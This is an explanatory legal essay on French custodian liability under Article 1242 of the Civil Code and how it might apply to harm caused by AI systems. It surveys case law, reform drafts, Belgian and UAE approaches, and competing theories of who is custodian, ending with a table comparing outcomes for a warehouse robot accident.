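# Custodian liability for things (garde de la chose) applied to harms caused by AI

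## When does French law hold a custodian liable for a thing?

Custodian liability (*responsabilité du fait des choses*) is a rule of French civil law that makes a person pay for damage caused by a thing in their custody, even if that person did nothing wrong. It rests on Article 1242 of the Civil Code and applies to ladders and wet floors as well as machines. Lawyers in France and other civil-law countries now ask whether it also covers harm from artificial intelligence, and who the custodian of an AI system would be. The answers depend on conditions that French judges developed in cases about boilers, lorries and staircases, with little guidance from the text of the Code.

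The ordinary French rule, in Articles 1240 and 1241, requires the victim to prove fault. Custodian liability removes that burden for every kind of thing, which is unusual in Europe. Gerhard Wagner's *Custodian’s Liability* (2012) described German and English law as reserving strict liability, or liability without fault, for abnormally dangerous activities. Luxembourg's courts followed the French ones closely. Belgium had copied the French text, but its courts required a defect in the thing. The Dutch code limited the rule to movable things that pose an abnormal danger.

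### From a linking phrase to a general rule

Paragraph 1 of Article 1242 makes people liable for damage caused by their own acts, by the acts of persons they must answer for, and by "des choses que l'on a sous sa garde" (things in their custody). The words were in Article 1384 until the Code was renumbered. The present version dates from 1 October 2016, according to Légifrance's official online *Code civil* (2021). The drafters of 1804 did not intend the phrase as a separate rule. Wagner explains that it only pointed ahead to two later articles, on animals (now 1243) and collapsing buildings (now 1244). A University of Orléans course, *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, treats it as an *annonce de plan*, an outline of what comes next.

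For most of the nineteenth century, courts did not rely on the phrase about things in one's custody. Then machines began to injure workers, who could rarely prove that the employer was at fault. In the Teffaine case, decided on 16 June 1896, a tugboat's boiler had exploded and killed a mechanic, and nobody could show that the employer was at fault. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court in civil matters, still held the employer liable by reading the phrase as a rule in its own right.

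Commentators disagree about how strict this first version was. Wagner reads Teffaine as creating a presumption of fault that a defendant could still rebut, but according to the Orléans course, liability was already strict in 1896. The Cour de cassation settled the matter on 13 February 1930, so the disagreement is mainly of historical interest. In Jand'heur, where a lorry had seriously injured a pedestrian, the court's joint chambers held that a custodian escapes liability only by proving force majeure or another external cause for which the custodian is not responsible. Proof of careful conduct is not enough. Parliament had already moved accidents at work, the setting of Teffaine, into a separate scheme by the statute of 9 April 1898, but the courts continued to apply the new reading of the Code to other accidents.

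### What the victim must prove

The victim must show that they suffered damage, that a thing played an active part in causing it (the "act of the thing"), and that the defendant had custody of the thing.

Proving damage is seldom an obstacle, but a contract between the victim and the defendant can be. Since 1911 the courts have required a victim with such a contract to sue on it rather than under Article 1242, so the article mostly benefits people who have no contract with the defendant. In contract, liability for breaching the duty of safety is sometimes strict and sometimes requires proof of fault.

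The word "thing" has hardly limited the article's scope. The jurist Philippe Delebecque recounts in *La responsabilité du fait des choses* that some scholars wanted to confine the article to dangerous things, and others wanted to treat things guided by a human hand differently from the rest. The courts rejected both proposals. A thing may be movable or fixed, in motion or at rest. In 2007, the Cour de cassation accepted that the floor of a flat counts as a thing.

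Judges use two presumptions to decide whether there was an "act of the thing". When a moving thing touches the victim, they presume that it played an active part. This applies to a train that strikes a traveller on the track and to a moving escalator on which a jostled customer falls. When the thing was at rest, or moved without touching anyone, they presume that its part was passive, because a thing can be present at an accident without causing it, as a sound staircase is when someone falls on it. The victim must then prove that the thing's position, condition or behaviour was abnormal.

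A vegetable peel on a shop floor met this test in 1979, and a letterbox that jutted into the path of a passer-by met it in 2001. Rulings on glass doors and walls were less consistent. Delebecque notes that for some years after 2000, several seemed to require only that the thing had contributed to the accident, while others went back to requiring abnormality. Two judgments of 24 February 2005 settled the matter by requiring abnormality. In one of them, a person had walked into a sliding glass door, which broke. The appeal court had found nothing abnormal about the door, but the Cour de cassation reasoned that a door that breaks in this way is fragile and therefore abnormal.

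In 2012 the Court ruled against the victim's side in the case of a 17-year-old boy who fell on an iron rod supporting a shrub and died of his injuries. He had climbed a low wall to reach the roof of a pool shelter, from which he meant to dive. The rod was rigid, upright and shorter than the shrub, as one would expect of a garden stake, and the Court found nothing abnormal in it. Bad upkeep does not by itself make a custodian liable. In 2022 the Court quashed a judgment against the custodian of a roof panel that had given way under a trespasser, because the appeal judges had not asked whether a well-kept panel would have held.

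Abnormal behaviour can satisfy the test without any contact. The Civil Code article on animals follows the same principles as the general rule, and Delebecque's *La responsabilité du fait des bâtiments ou du fait des animaux* describes a 2019 case in which two large dogs off the lead burst from a bank above a lane and ran towards two riders. The dogs stayed at least ten metres away and showed no aggression, but one horse bolted and its rider fell. The Cour de cassation agreed that the dogs had behaved abnormally.

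### Custody as use, direction and control

The Code does not define custody. The definition comes from Franck, which the joint chambers decided on 2 December 1941. A thief took Dr Franck's car, which then ran a man over. Franck was sued on the argument that a custodian must bear the risk of theft. The judges disagreed, holding that custody had passed to the thief because Franck was "privé de l'usage, de la direction et du contrôle de sa voiture" (deprived of the use, direction and control of his car). On this view, custody is actual power over a thing, regardless of legal title. The Orléans course explains control as the power to instruct others how to use the thing, and direction as the power to decide what it is for.

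Victims seldom have to prove these powers, because the courts presume that the owner is the custodian. To rebut the presumption, the owner must show that custody had passed to someone else, and the results are hard to predict. A shopper becomes the custodian of a supermarket trolley. In a 1999 judgment, the Cour de cassation stressed that the customer used the trolley freely, without directions from the store, and that the trolley had no dynamism of its own. An employer, however, keeps custody of the things that employees use at work. Someone who borrows a neighbour's ladder to mend his own roof therefore becomes its custodian, but a fruit picker on the employer's ladder does not, although both have much the same freedom in handling it. According to the Orléans course, the difference is that custody tends to stay with the person who benefits from the thing's use.

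The power to give instructions does not by itself transfer custody. In a case the Cour de cassation decided in 2020, a horse bolted at a bull-running event and injured a spectator. The event's supervisor had to set the route, choose the horses and riders, and assign their places. The court held that the horse's owner, who was riding it, had kept at least its use and control and remained its custodian.

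In principle a thing has one custodian, but people who use it together can share custody, for example when they cut down a tree together. For certain products, the courts have also split custody, making the manufacturer liable for harm caused by the product's structure and the holder liable for harm caused by its behaviour.

A custodian need not understand what he is doing. The leading authority is the Cour de cassation's *Gabillet v. Noye* (1984). A small boy, Eric Gabillet, fell when the improvised see-saw he was sitting on broke, and the stick in his hand put out the eye of his friend Philippe Noye. Eric's parents argued that nobody can be a custodian without discernment. The Court held that Eric had the use, direction and control of the stick, and that the appeal judges did not need to ask whether he had discernment.

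### Defences

Since the absence of fault is no excuse, a custodian's main defence is force majeure, an external event that was unforeseeable and irresistible. The custodian must prove it, as the Cour de cassation's *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981) illustrates. A bottle of cider exploded in a shop and injured an employee. The appeal court dismissed her claim because only her own testimony indicated that the bottle had burst spontaneously. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision because the bottle had a dangerous propensity of its own, so she did not have to identify an external cause of the explosion. The custodian of such a thing is therefore liable even for accidents that nobody can explain.

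The courts apply the three tests strictly. In 2005 the French national railway, the SNCF, sought full release from liability after one of its trains hit a drunk passenger. The man had boarded the wrong train, fallen asleep and climbed down on the track side in the dark. The Court refused because the railway should have checked that the carriages were empty before sending them to the depot. In two judgments of 8 February 2018, the Court was more lenient towards carriers and accepted third parties' attacks on passengers as force majeure.

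The victim's own fault usually reduces the award, and it releases the custodian completely only if it amounts to force majeure. In a 2004 case, a man who walked inattentively into a glass wall he had passed shortly before bore a third of his loss, and the custodian paid the rest. In Desmares (1982), the Court refused any reduction short of force majeure, but it has since given up that position. Since 2010, a custodian can no longer object that the victim had accepted the risks of an activity such as a sport.

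### Custody and ownership in practice

Franck suggests that whoever has physical control of the thing is liable. Aude Denizot (2026), in *La responsabilidad del propietario por el hecho de sus cosas*, argues that the courts cite this test but apply a different one. In most of the disputes, she writes, the owner has clearly lost physical control but still fails to prove that custody was transferred.

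Her first example is a judgment of 26 November 2020. An eleven-year-old boy whose mother was visiting friends found a pistol in their basement and injured himself with it. He had physical possession of the pistol, as the thief had of Franck's car, and the owners were upstairs, unaware. The Court nevertheless held that a child of that age had not acquired direction and control of it. This is difficult to reconcile with Gabillet, where the boy's age made no difference, although both rulings left the injured child with someone to sue. In a second case, from 2002, a man bought a ladder for a woman, brought it to her home to hang her curtains, and fell. The Court treated her as custodian although she had never touched the ladder.

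Denizot defends the results but not the reasoning. Article 1243 already makes an animal's owner liable when the animal has strayed or escaped, so the Code accepts liability without custody. She argues that whoever acquires a pistol or a lawnmower creates a risk and should pay for the resulting harm. She adds that the owner is best placed to insure, relying on Geneviève Viney, a leading writer on French liability law, who sees the custodian's liability as above all a way to determine who must take out insurance. Denizot admits that the scheme leaves an odd gap, since owners hurt by their own ladders or mowers receive nothing without extra cover, whereas they could claim compensation if a neighbour's hurt them.

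Denizot's evidence supports a strong tendency more than a rule. The ladder case fits the profit theory equally well, because the man was working for the woman's benefit. Ownership explains the pistol case better than the profit theory does. But shoppers do become custodians of trolleys, and Denizot cites rulings of 2017 and 2023 in which custody passed to a professional who was holding the thing. She criticises those rulings for tying liability to skill and so reintroducing fault. An owner who has handed a thing over can therefore still avoid liability, but has the weaker case.

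### Motor vehicles

Article 1242 applies only where no special statute does, so Wagner calls it a fall-back provision. Parliament has made separate rules for several fields, including fires (since 1922), where the victim must prove fault, and defective products (since 1998). The most important exception here is the traffic accident statute of 5 July 1985, known as the *loi Badinter*. It governs compensation for victims of any traffic accident involving a motor land vehicle, and they cannot choose Article 1242 instead.

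The 1985 law covers self-driving cars because they are motor land vehicles, whether a person or a program is steering. Most accidents with such cars therefore fall outside custodian liability under the Code. Custody still matters under the 1985 law. In 2009 the Cour de cassation treated the driver of a hired quad bike as its custodian because he alone had command of it, even though the hire company's employee had chosen the route and accompanied the tour. The Code's general rule still applies to trains and trams on their own tracks, and to some accidents away from ordinary traffic, such as one the Court decided in 2023, in which a motorcyclist had struck a person who had stopped on a private circuit.

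## Is an AI system a "thing", and does it cause damage in the way the rule requires?

Outside road traffic, the question of custody arises only if the AI system is a "thing" and played an active part in the damage. A robot or a drone easily qualifies as a thing, because the courts have applied Article 1242 to machines for more than a century. A chatbot or a diagnostic model is harder to classify, since it has no body of its own. The Cour d'appel de Paris noted in its guidance for practitioners, *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA ?* (2025), that there was no established case law on harm from AI. It wrote that Article 1242 "could" apply to an AI system in a professional's custody, and did not restrict this to systems with a physical form.

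### Does the word "thing" cover software?

One argument for including software is that Article 1242 uses the word "things" without any adjective. The courts have already refused to narrow the word in other ways, so it would be odd if they now added a limit that the text lacks. The idea of custody also supports including software. Simonyan (2021), in *Le droit face à l'intelligence artificielle*, quotes the jurist Muriel Fabre-Magnan, for whom custody is less a matter of physical handling than of the power to supervise a thing and keep it from causing damage. People can have that power over a program.

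Several textbook writers argue that an intangible thing cannot hurt anyone by itself. A ladder can injure a person directly, but information does harm only through what somebody does with it, and the law of fault already covers that person's conduct. Vial (2022), in *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle et responsabilité civile*, agrees, and considers the limit to tangible things almost enough on its own to exclude AI systems from Article 1242, apart from those built into robotic devices. Vial also cites the opposite view of Danjaume, who argued in 1996 that the article could apply to information.

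The few decisions on intangible things reach different results, and none concerns AI. Simonyan cites a 1954 ruling in which the Lyon Court of Appeal applied the article to electric current. In 1992 a Paris court of first instance held that the image produced by a live television broadcast was a thing, partly because people could copy and archive it. In 2014, however, the Paris Court of Appeal held that nobody can have custody of an electronic message. The judges reasoned that a person can have custody only of the message's physical medium, and that any damage from the message itself necessarily results from a human act.

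The 2014 ruling is the latest of the three and the least favourable to victims, but its reasoning depends on the fact that a message does nothing until someone reads it. Simonyan distinguishes AI from information on this basis, with the example of a smartphone program that turns up a house's heating until the heat causes damage, without anyone having to read anything. The distinction is weaker for a chatbot, whose answers are text and do harm only if a person acts on them.

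A victim could also avoid the problem by naming the hardware as the thing, since all software needs a machine to run on. This works when the machine itself causes the harm, as in the heating example, where the radiators are tangible and have behaved abnormally. It works badly for a model in a data centre, where the server has worked normally and may belong to a company with no connection to the model. If any hardware were enough, a limit to tangible things would exclude no software, so a court that took the limit seriously would have to ask whether the machine did more than host the program.

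### The French reform drafts

Three reform texts would have settled the question by excluding software. The Ministry of Justice released the first on 29 April 2016. Draft Article 1243, as translated by Dejean de La Batie (2016) in *Proposals Reforming French Civil Liability*, kept liability without fault but limited it to "tangible things" in a person's custody. It also codified the judges' presumption about moving things. Otherwise, the victim would have to prove a defect, or something abnormal about the thing's position, condition or behaviour.

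The ministry's revised draft of 13 March 2017 also excluded intangible things, according to Simonyan. A working group that took part in the ministry's public consultation explained the exclusion by saying it found it hard to accept that an intangible asset could, by itself, harm a person or another asset.

Senate bill no. 678 of 29 July 2020, which Vial reproduces, was almost identical. It imposed strict liability for "choses corporelles" (tangible things) in a person's custody, with the same presumption for moving things and the same requirement to prove a defect or abnormality in other cases. Vial objects that a test of abnormality reintroduces fault, because a thing usually ends up in an abnormal position when its custodian has been careless. But this objection applies equally to existing case law, since judges already require abnormality when a thing was at rest.

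None of the three texts has become law, so Article 1242 still refers to "things" without the adjective "corporeal". The government never put its two drafts before Parliament, and Vial was still discussing the Senate bill as a proposal at the end of 2022.

It is unclear whether the drafts reflect the present law. Vial describes the 2020 bill as a restatement of existing rules, which would mean that the rule was already limited to tangible things. But the drafters had to add the word "tangible", and Vial supports the limit by citing legal writers rather than judgments. French judges therefore remain free to include software, although those who have tried to rewrite the rule have consistently wanted to exclude it.

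### Belgium's choice

Belgium has enacted the restriction to tangible things that France only drafted. Under Article 6.16 of its new Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2025, the custodian of a tangible thing is liable without fault for damage caused by a defect in that thing. According to Meunier's University of Liège law thesis, *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, the bill of 8 March 2023 referred simply to "things". The MP Koen Geens and others then tabled an amendment adding "corporelle" ("tangible"), with the stated aim of clarifying the article's scope. The Belgian Cour de cassation had already excluded intangible things under the old Code, but some scholars still wondered whether software might qualify. In Meunier's view, the amendment ended that debate.

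Self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones are still covered, because the object that does the damage is tangible even if its software caused the accident. Diagnostic programs, chatbots and image generators are not covered, so people harmed by them must prove fault or turn to product liability, which the new EU directive extends to software.

A Belgian victim must also show that the machine lacked the safety people could legitimately expect, whereas in France someone struck by a moving machine need not show that anything was wrong with it. Meunier doubts that the Belgian test suits systems that continue to learn in use, because the idea of a defect was meant for hidden flaws, and a model may be sound when its developer trains it and then drift as new data come in. Meunier leaves open whether such drift counts as a defect. The wording seems wide enough to include it, since a robot that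 has become dangerous lacks the safety people could legitimately expect, regardless of when it changed.

### Three accidents and the act of the thing

If a French court accepts that the AI system is a thing, the victim must still prove that it played an active part in the damage. The Cour de cassation usually requires only that the thing was the instrument of the damage "ne fût-ce que pour partie" (if only in part). How easily a victim can meet this requirement depends on the kind of accident.

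Suppose a robot arm swings and hits a visitor on a factory tour. (An injured employee would come under the separate scheme for accidents at work.) Because the arm was moving and touched the victim, judges presume that it played an active part. The visitor does not have to explain why it moved or obtain its code, and the presence of AI makes no difference to the proof. If the arm was still and the visitor walked into it, the visitor would have to prove something abnormal, for instance that the arm had stopped across a marked walkway. A victim whom the arm never touched can also succeed. Simonyan cites a 2004 case in which the court found liability for a drowning caused by waves from a passing boat, although the boat never touched the victim.

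Suppose a diagnostic model recommends a drug, a doctor prescribes it, and the patient suffers harm. Since 2002, French health law has made doctors and hospitals liable for diagnosis and treatment only if they were at fault, with an exception for defective health products. The patient would therefore be more likely to sue the developer under Article 1242. Because the model made no physical contact with the patient, the patient must prove that its advice was abnormal.

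The lawyer Philippe Métais warns in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?* (2024) that this can be difficult, because algorithms are complex and the exact origin of a defect is often hard to establish. But the courts have not always required proof of the origin. In the 2005 glass-door case, the Cour de cassation inferred that the door was fragile from the fact that it broke. A patient could similarly rely on the advice itself. If the model recommends penicillin to someone whose file records an allergy to it, the advice is abnormal regardless of what happened inside the model.

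Ordinary mistakes are harder to prove abnormal. If a model is known to misread five scans in a hundred, its developer can argue that one more misreading is normal performance. The patient would probably need an expert to show that competent doctors, or comparable models, would have read the same scan correctly.

The doctor's decision is a further obstacle. It does not automatically defeat the claim, since the model need only have contributed in part to the harm. But a court that followed the 2014 ruling on electronic messages would say that the harm came from the prescription. The outcome should depend largely on how well the doctor could judge the advice. If the model's output included reasons that the doctor could check against the patient's file, it served much like a textbook, and the prescription looks like the true cause. If the model calculated a dose from more data than anyone could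 review in the time available, the doctor's approval added little, and the case that the model played an active part is much stronger.

In the last case, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes a company's customer records. No human decision comes between the system's output and the loss, so the reasoning of 2014 does not fit. But the program and the records are both intangible, so this case is the least likely to succeed before a court that requires a tangible thing. It is also doubtful that the presumption based on contact would apply, because judges developed it for physical collisions and may not accept that a program "touches" a file.

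The company would then have to prove abnormal behaviour, and the agent's logs may make that fairly easy. An agent that was supposed to sort invoices but erased customer records has behaved abnormally. If its user told it to delete everything more than five years old and it did so, it behaved normally, and the mistake was in the instruction.

Many companies in this position could not use Article 1242 anyway. A company that was the agent's custodian cannot claim against itself, and one that bought the agent as a service must sue the supplier in contract. The article would mainly help outsiders, such as a firm that shares a server with a stranger whose agent wipes the firm's records.

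### Unforeseeable behaviour as force majeure

Unpredictability is seldom a defence for the custodian of an AI system, because force majeure requires an external event. Often nobody could have predicted what a system that learns would do, but its strange output comes from its own weights (the numerical values it acquired in training) and from the way it processes data. The explosions of the boiler in Teffaine and of the cider bottle were no more predictable, and the Court treated neither as an external event.

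The rule on animals follows the same logic. Vial observes that Article 1243 makes an animal's owner or user liable for the damage it causes, even though the animal moves of its own accord and can cause damage without human prompting. Vial does not suggest classing AI systems as animals, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that unpredictable behaviour should excuse a custodian, since strict liability for animals exists largely because they are unpredictable. The question does not arise in traffic accidents involving self-driving cars, because the 1985 law bars drivers and custodians from pleading force majeure against victims.

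The other two tests are also difficult to meet. The EU AI Act defines AI systems partly by their autonomy and their possible capacity to adapt after deployment. A deployer may be unable to foresee a particular error, but can certainly foresee errors in general. The damage is also not irresistible if the custodian could have restricted the system's access, kept backups or required human approval for risky steps. The Cour de cassation reasoned this way against the SNCF, which it said should have checked its carriages. The defence is more plausible when a hacker takes over a robot, because the attack comes from outside. A custodian with good security might then benefit from the leniency that the Court showed in 2018 towards carriers whose passengers were attacked.

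The best argument for a wider defence is that "external" should mean external to the defendant, even if the event happened inside the thing. A hospital that rents a closed model cannot inspect or retrain it, and may not know when the supplier's next update will change its behaviour. To the hospital, a bizarre output is as much an outside event as a storm. The 2016 reform draft gives this view some support. In Dejean de La Batie's translation, Article 1253 defined force majeure outside contract as an event that the defendant could not prevent "through appropriate measures", or whose consequences they could not avoid by such measures. It did not separately require the event to be external or even unforeseeable.

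That definition never became law, and it would be hard to reconcile with the older cases. A shopkeeper cannot see a weakness in a cider bottle either, and since Jand'heur custodians have not been able to escape liability just by showing that they were careful. The hospital also chose to use the model and could have had its staff check the output. If it had no power over how the model behaved, the more natural conclusion is that it never had custody of that behaviour. The victim would then have a claim against the developer, provided that the developer counts as a custodian.

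## Who is the custodian of an AI system: developer, deployer or user?

The thief in Franck had use, direction and control of the car as soon as he drove away. With an AI system, the developer who trains and updates the model, the deployer who sets its task and permissions, and the user who prompts it may share these powers.

### Who has use, direction and control?

A person uses a thing by making it serve their own activity, generally in their own interest. A deployer clearly does this, for example when a shop runs a chatbot to answer its customers. Simonyan argues that the developer often uses the system too, because it collects data from the people who work with the system. That seems too broad, since it would be odd to call a carmaker the user of every car it has sold just because it collects sensor readings from them.

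Direction is the power to decide what the thing does. The deployer chooses the task, connects the system to files or machines, and limits what it may do with them. The user gives orders within those limits. The developer keeps a share of direction, as Simonyan points out, because even an algorithm that learns follows rules the developer fixed beforehand. Anyone who rewrites the source code and decides how the system will work takes over that share from the developer.

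Writers disagree most about control, which Simonyan defines, following a 1993 judgment of the Cour de cassation, as the ability to prevent damage. The jurist Alexandra Mendoza-Caminade objected that a machine escapes human control once its program no longer fixes its actions in advance, which would rule out custody. Simonyan replies that the developer exercises control beforehand, through the code and the training data, and that the person running a robot exercises it afterwards, by switching off a machine that malfunctions. Usually, though, only the developer can correct the malfunction with an update, so a deployer can stop the system but not repair it.

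Vermeys (2018), writing on Quebec law in *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, is more sceptical. The paper starts from the jurist Jean Carbonnier's view that a custodian must master every element of a thing, perhaps including its "secrets internes" (internal secrets). Users cannot do this because developers often keep their code secret, and programmers cannot because a system that learns from new data gradually departs from its original programming. On this test, nobody would have custody of the system. But French courts seldom require so much of a custodian. They held, for example, that Eric Gabillet had custody of his stick although he was too young to understand what it could do.

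On the ordinary test, the deployer is the strongest candidate in most cases. The developer is also a serious candidate when it rents out access to a model on its own servers, because it still owns the model and can change it at any time, and the courts presume that an owner is the custodian. Under the 1993 judgment, a professional owner who entrusts a thing to someone also keeps custody if they failed to warn of a risk that person could not normally foresee. A developer could therefore remain the custodian if it knows its model invents drug doses and does not tell the hospital renting it.

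The user is usually the weakest candidate. Employers keep custody of the things their employees use at work, so an employee who prompts the company's system does not become its custodian. A customer who types into a shop's chatbot cannot change its settings or permissions. The Cour de cassation did treat a shopper as the custodian of a supermarket trolley, but partly because the trolley had no dynamism of its own, which an AI system arguably has. Private individuals who run an AI agent on their own computers, with their own passwords, are stronger candidates because they alone set its task and can stop it.

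### Structure and behaviour

French law already has a way to divide custody of a thing between its maker and its holder, which Berthold Goldman proposed in a 1946 thesis at Lyon. Under his proposal, the holder is custodian of the behaviour and is liable for damage that results from the way people use the thing. The custodian of the structure, usually the manufacturer, is liable for damage that results from the thing's internal make-up.

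The Cour de cassation adopted the idea on 5 January 1956 in the liquid oxygen case, after oxygen cylinders exploded. It held that an owner who entrusts a thing to someone else remains liable unless that person gained every means of preventing the harm. It said the appeal judges should have checked whether the holder could supervise and control "tous les éléments" (all the elements) of the cylinder. Someone who only stores or carries a sealed cylinder can keep it upright and away from heat, but cannot inspect the metal from inside.

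Later judgments confined the split to a small class of things. Simonyan cites a 1975 ruling that limited it to dangerous things with a dynamism of their own, and a 2003 ruling that required both an internal dynamism and an internal defect. In a case decided in 2007, passengers sued a flying club after an air accident. The club could be liable under Article 1242 only as custodian of the aircraft's structure, and the aircraft had been in perfect condition at take-off.

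According to Vial, the courts applied the split unevenly, sometimes to things that were not dangerous in themselves, and then gradually abandoned it. Special statutes on traffic accidents and defective products came to cover many of the cases where it had been used. Scholars also disliked it. Luc Grynbaum objected that asking who could have prevented the damage reintroduces a search for fault into a liability that is supposed to be independent of fault. The Cour de cassation has nonetheless used the split in a traffic case, to hold a vehicle's owner liable under the 1985 law.

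AI has revived interest in Goldman's theory. In its guidance of June 2025, the Cour d'appel de Paris suggested that, because AI systems are autonomous, his split of custody "could" be used to divide liability between the developer and the deployer. The court made this suggestion in one sentence and did not explain how to decide which of them is liable for a particular error.

Sometimes the answer is obvious. If an update makes a robot ignore its safety sensor, the harm comes from the robot's structure and the developer should pay. If a deployer takes a sound robot designed for a fenced cell and puts it in a public corridor, the harm comes from the robot's behaviour and the deployer should pay. An AI system also seems to have the dynamism that the courts require, although a judge who also requires danger might decide that a robot qualifies but a translation program does not.

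### The main objection: nobody can tell which custody failed

The split assumes that a thing's make-up and its use are separate causes of damage. Meunier argues that they are not separate in a system that learns. The developer chooses the neural network's architecture, the initial training data and the training settings. The deployer feeds the system data from its business and may fine-tune it by training it further on its own examples. The user's prompts influence each output. Each has partial mastery of the system, but none has use, direction and control together. Some systems also change after deployment without any human intervening.

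Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a nurse the wrong dose for a patient. The original model was weak at arithmetic, the hospital's fine-tuning trained it to answer without showing its calculation, and the nurse's prompt left out the patient's weight. The answer might have been right if any one of these had been different. If the patient sues the developer and the hospital separately, the developer will blame the fine-tuning and the prompt, and the hospital will blame the model. If custody is split between them, the patient could lose both cases, although everyone accepts that the system gave the wrong dose.

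Vermeys describes a similar difficulty with a car that fails to stop at a junction. The brakes may have failed, the programmer may have left out an instruction, the training data may have contained no similar scene, or someone may have put a sticker on the stop sign. An expert can find a broken bolt, but even the programmer may be unable to explain what a learning algorithm did.

Simonyan adds that the same person may have both kinds of custody in Goldman's theory. The holder of an ordinary machine decides how it behaves, but the developer of an AI system has largely settled its behaviour in advance, and so would have both. However, a deployer with technical skills can change the settings or the code, and then it is again unclear who caused what.

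The part of the objection that concerns proof may be overstated. Experts can sometimes rerun an accident by feeding the same inputs to the version that ran before an update. If that version behaves safely, the update is the likely cause. This works less well when the system has changed gradually or the developer has deleted the old version. Judges could then rely on the presumption against the owner. The victim would sue the owner, who would have to show that the fault lay in a structure somebody else controlled.

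The other part of the objection is that perhaps nobody controls the AI system at all. Better evidence cannot resolve this, so defenders of custody have to change the requirements for custody.

### Can custody be adapted?

One solution is joint custody. Meunier considers treating both the developer and the deployer as custodians. Each would be liable to the victim for the full loss and could then claim against the other, so the victim would not have to find out which of them was the "real" custodian.

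French courts accept joint custody only where several people exercise the same powers over a thing together and none of them is in command. Simonyan's example is people who own a robot in common. A developer and a deployer have different powers, so they do not meet this condition. Meunier cites Belgian case law on the shared parts of apartment buildings as a precedent, but in the 2010 ruling the custodian was the owners' association, which is a single body. Joint custody would also be hard on a small deployer, which might have to pay for harm caused by an update it could neither inspect nor refuse. It would protect victims well, but a court would have to relax the existing conditions to apply it.

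A less radical answer is that control means the power to supervise and stop a thing, even if the custodian cannot predict what it will do. This fits the older cases, including the one in which a rider remained the custodian of a horse that bolted at a bull-running event, although nobody could have known what it would do. A deployer that can pause a robot, withdraw an agent's permissions or require human approval also has control, even if it cannot explain the system's outputs. Simonyan considers a possible obstacle, a 2013 judgment in which the Cour de cassation held that a search engine's operator had not intended the associations its automatic suggestions produced. But that case concerned liability for fault, and custody does not require intention.

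On this reading the deployer will usually be liable. The reading is less convincing where the power to stop the system is only theoretical, because an agent can delete a database before anyone can intervene. But the deployer could still have withheld access to the database, so the permissions it grants matter more than how quickly it can react. French law is also stricter here than Quebec law, where custodians escape liability by proving that they committed no fault. Vermeys expects the user of an AI system to prove this fairly easily, since no reasonable person could be expected to master a neural network, but the same argument would fail in France.

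Simonyan prefers to borrow from the law on animals, because liability under Article 1243 continues after the animal has escaped. Following the jurist Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, Simonyan defines the custodian of an AI system as whoever takes the initiative of running it, even if they later lose control of it. Armenian law, which the thesis compares with French law, similarly makes the owner or lawful possessor of an especially dangerous thing liable whether or not anyone could control it.

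This removes the problem of missing control, but Article 1243 covers only animals, so Parliament would probably have to enact the new rule. A rule modelled on that article would also leave the deployer with the whole loss, even though the developer, unlike a breeder who has sold a dog, can still change the robot's behaviour overnight from another country.

Abdou (2025), in *Custodian of Autonomous AI Systems in the UAE*, proposes a similar change for the United Arab Emirates, whose civil code makes people liable for harm caused by machines and by things that need special care. Abdou would replace actual custody with "legal custody", which would require the operator, meaning whoever exploits the system, to keep it from harming others whether or not they physically control it. Each system would carry a registration number, like a car's chassis number, so that victims could find its operator.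 Compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund would cover the losses.

Abdou lets the operator plead a manufacturing defect or a programming error as an external cause, which leaves a large gap in the scheme. Such faults will often be the best explanation of an AI accident, so the operator would escape liability in many of the cases the scheme is meant to cover. A French deployer could not rely on this defence, because French courts treat a thing's hidden flaws as internal to it.

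### Should another rule replace custody?

Vial argues that custody should not apply to AI at all, because a system that can act without its supposed custodian undermines the idea of control. The statute proposed in the thesis would impose liability without fault and divide it according to the system's autonomy. It has no separate category for deployers, so a business that runs a system would count as its user.

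If the user has almost complete control over how the system learns and acts, the user alone compensates an injured third party. If the user has less control over how the system learns but can still stop or change its actions, the user and the developer each bear half the loss. If the user can only check results and stop the system, the developer bears more than half, for example 75%. If the system is fully autonomous, the developer bears the whole loss. Where two parties share the loss, the victim can claim all of it from either. If nobody can identify the developer or the supplier, the user is liable in the developer's place, which gives users a reason to avoid unregistered systems.

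Vial's shares depend on a classification made before the accident, so nobody has to trace the error to its source, as they would under split custody. But Vial also makes the developer solely liable for any design defect, and defines a defect as an action that is abnormal given the system's purpose, technical characteristics, training and context. A robot that strikes a bystander has almost always acted abnormally in this sense, so in practice the developer would usually pay everything, regardless of the percentages.

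A more radical idea was to make the machine itself liable. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament raised the possibility of eventually treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" that must compensate for the damage they cause. Vermeys mentions that the law has at times given legal personality to temples, idols and ships, and that companies once seemed just as unlikely to receive it. Unlike a company, however, a robot has no assets from which to pay its victims.

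Supporters suggested a fund or collective insurance to fill the gap. Abdou replies that the law can require operators to insure, which makes legal personality for the robot unnecessary. Meunier adds that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility and that electronic personhood would relieve the humans behind it of too much responsibility. The Cour d'appel de Paris shares this last concern and notes that an AI system would become a legal person while remaining an object of intellectual property. According to its guidance, all intergovernmental authorities have now rejected the idea of electronic personhood.

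### A warehouse accident under each theory

Suppose a warehouse company buys a robot arm from its developer and bolts it to the floor to lift pallets. One night the developer installs an update. The next morning the arm swings beyond its marked area and injures a visitor, who has no contract with either company and whose loss is €200,000. The 1985 traffic law does not apply because the arm is not a vehicle. Judges would presume that the moving arm played an active part in the injury, so the dispute is about who must pay.

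| Theory | Who owes the visitor €200,000 | Who bears the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided custody | The warehouse company, unless it shows that the developer kept custody | The warehouse company, except for what it recovers under its contract with the developer |
| Split custody | The developer if the update was at fault, or the warehouse company if its use of the arm was | The company that paid, since the other had no custody of what failed |
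| Joint custody | Both, each for the full sum | €100,000 each, if the court divides the loss equally |
| Custody on the animal model | The warehouse company, even if the update deprived it of all control | The warehouse company, with the same claim under the contract |
| Legal custody (the UAE proposal) | The warehouse company or its insurer, unless a programming error was the cause | If that defence succeeds, the developer or the guarantee fund |
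| Special statute, if the company could only check results and stop the arm | Both, each for the full sum, or the developer alone if there was a design defect | €150,000 for the developer and €50,000 for the warehouse company, or everything for the developer |
| Electronic personhood | The robot | The robot's fund or insurer, and the visitor for anything they do not cover |

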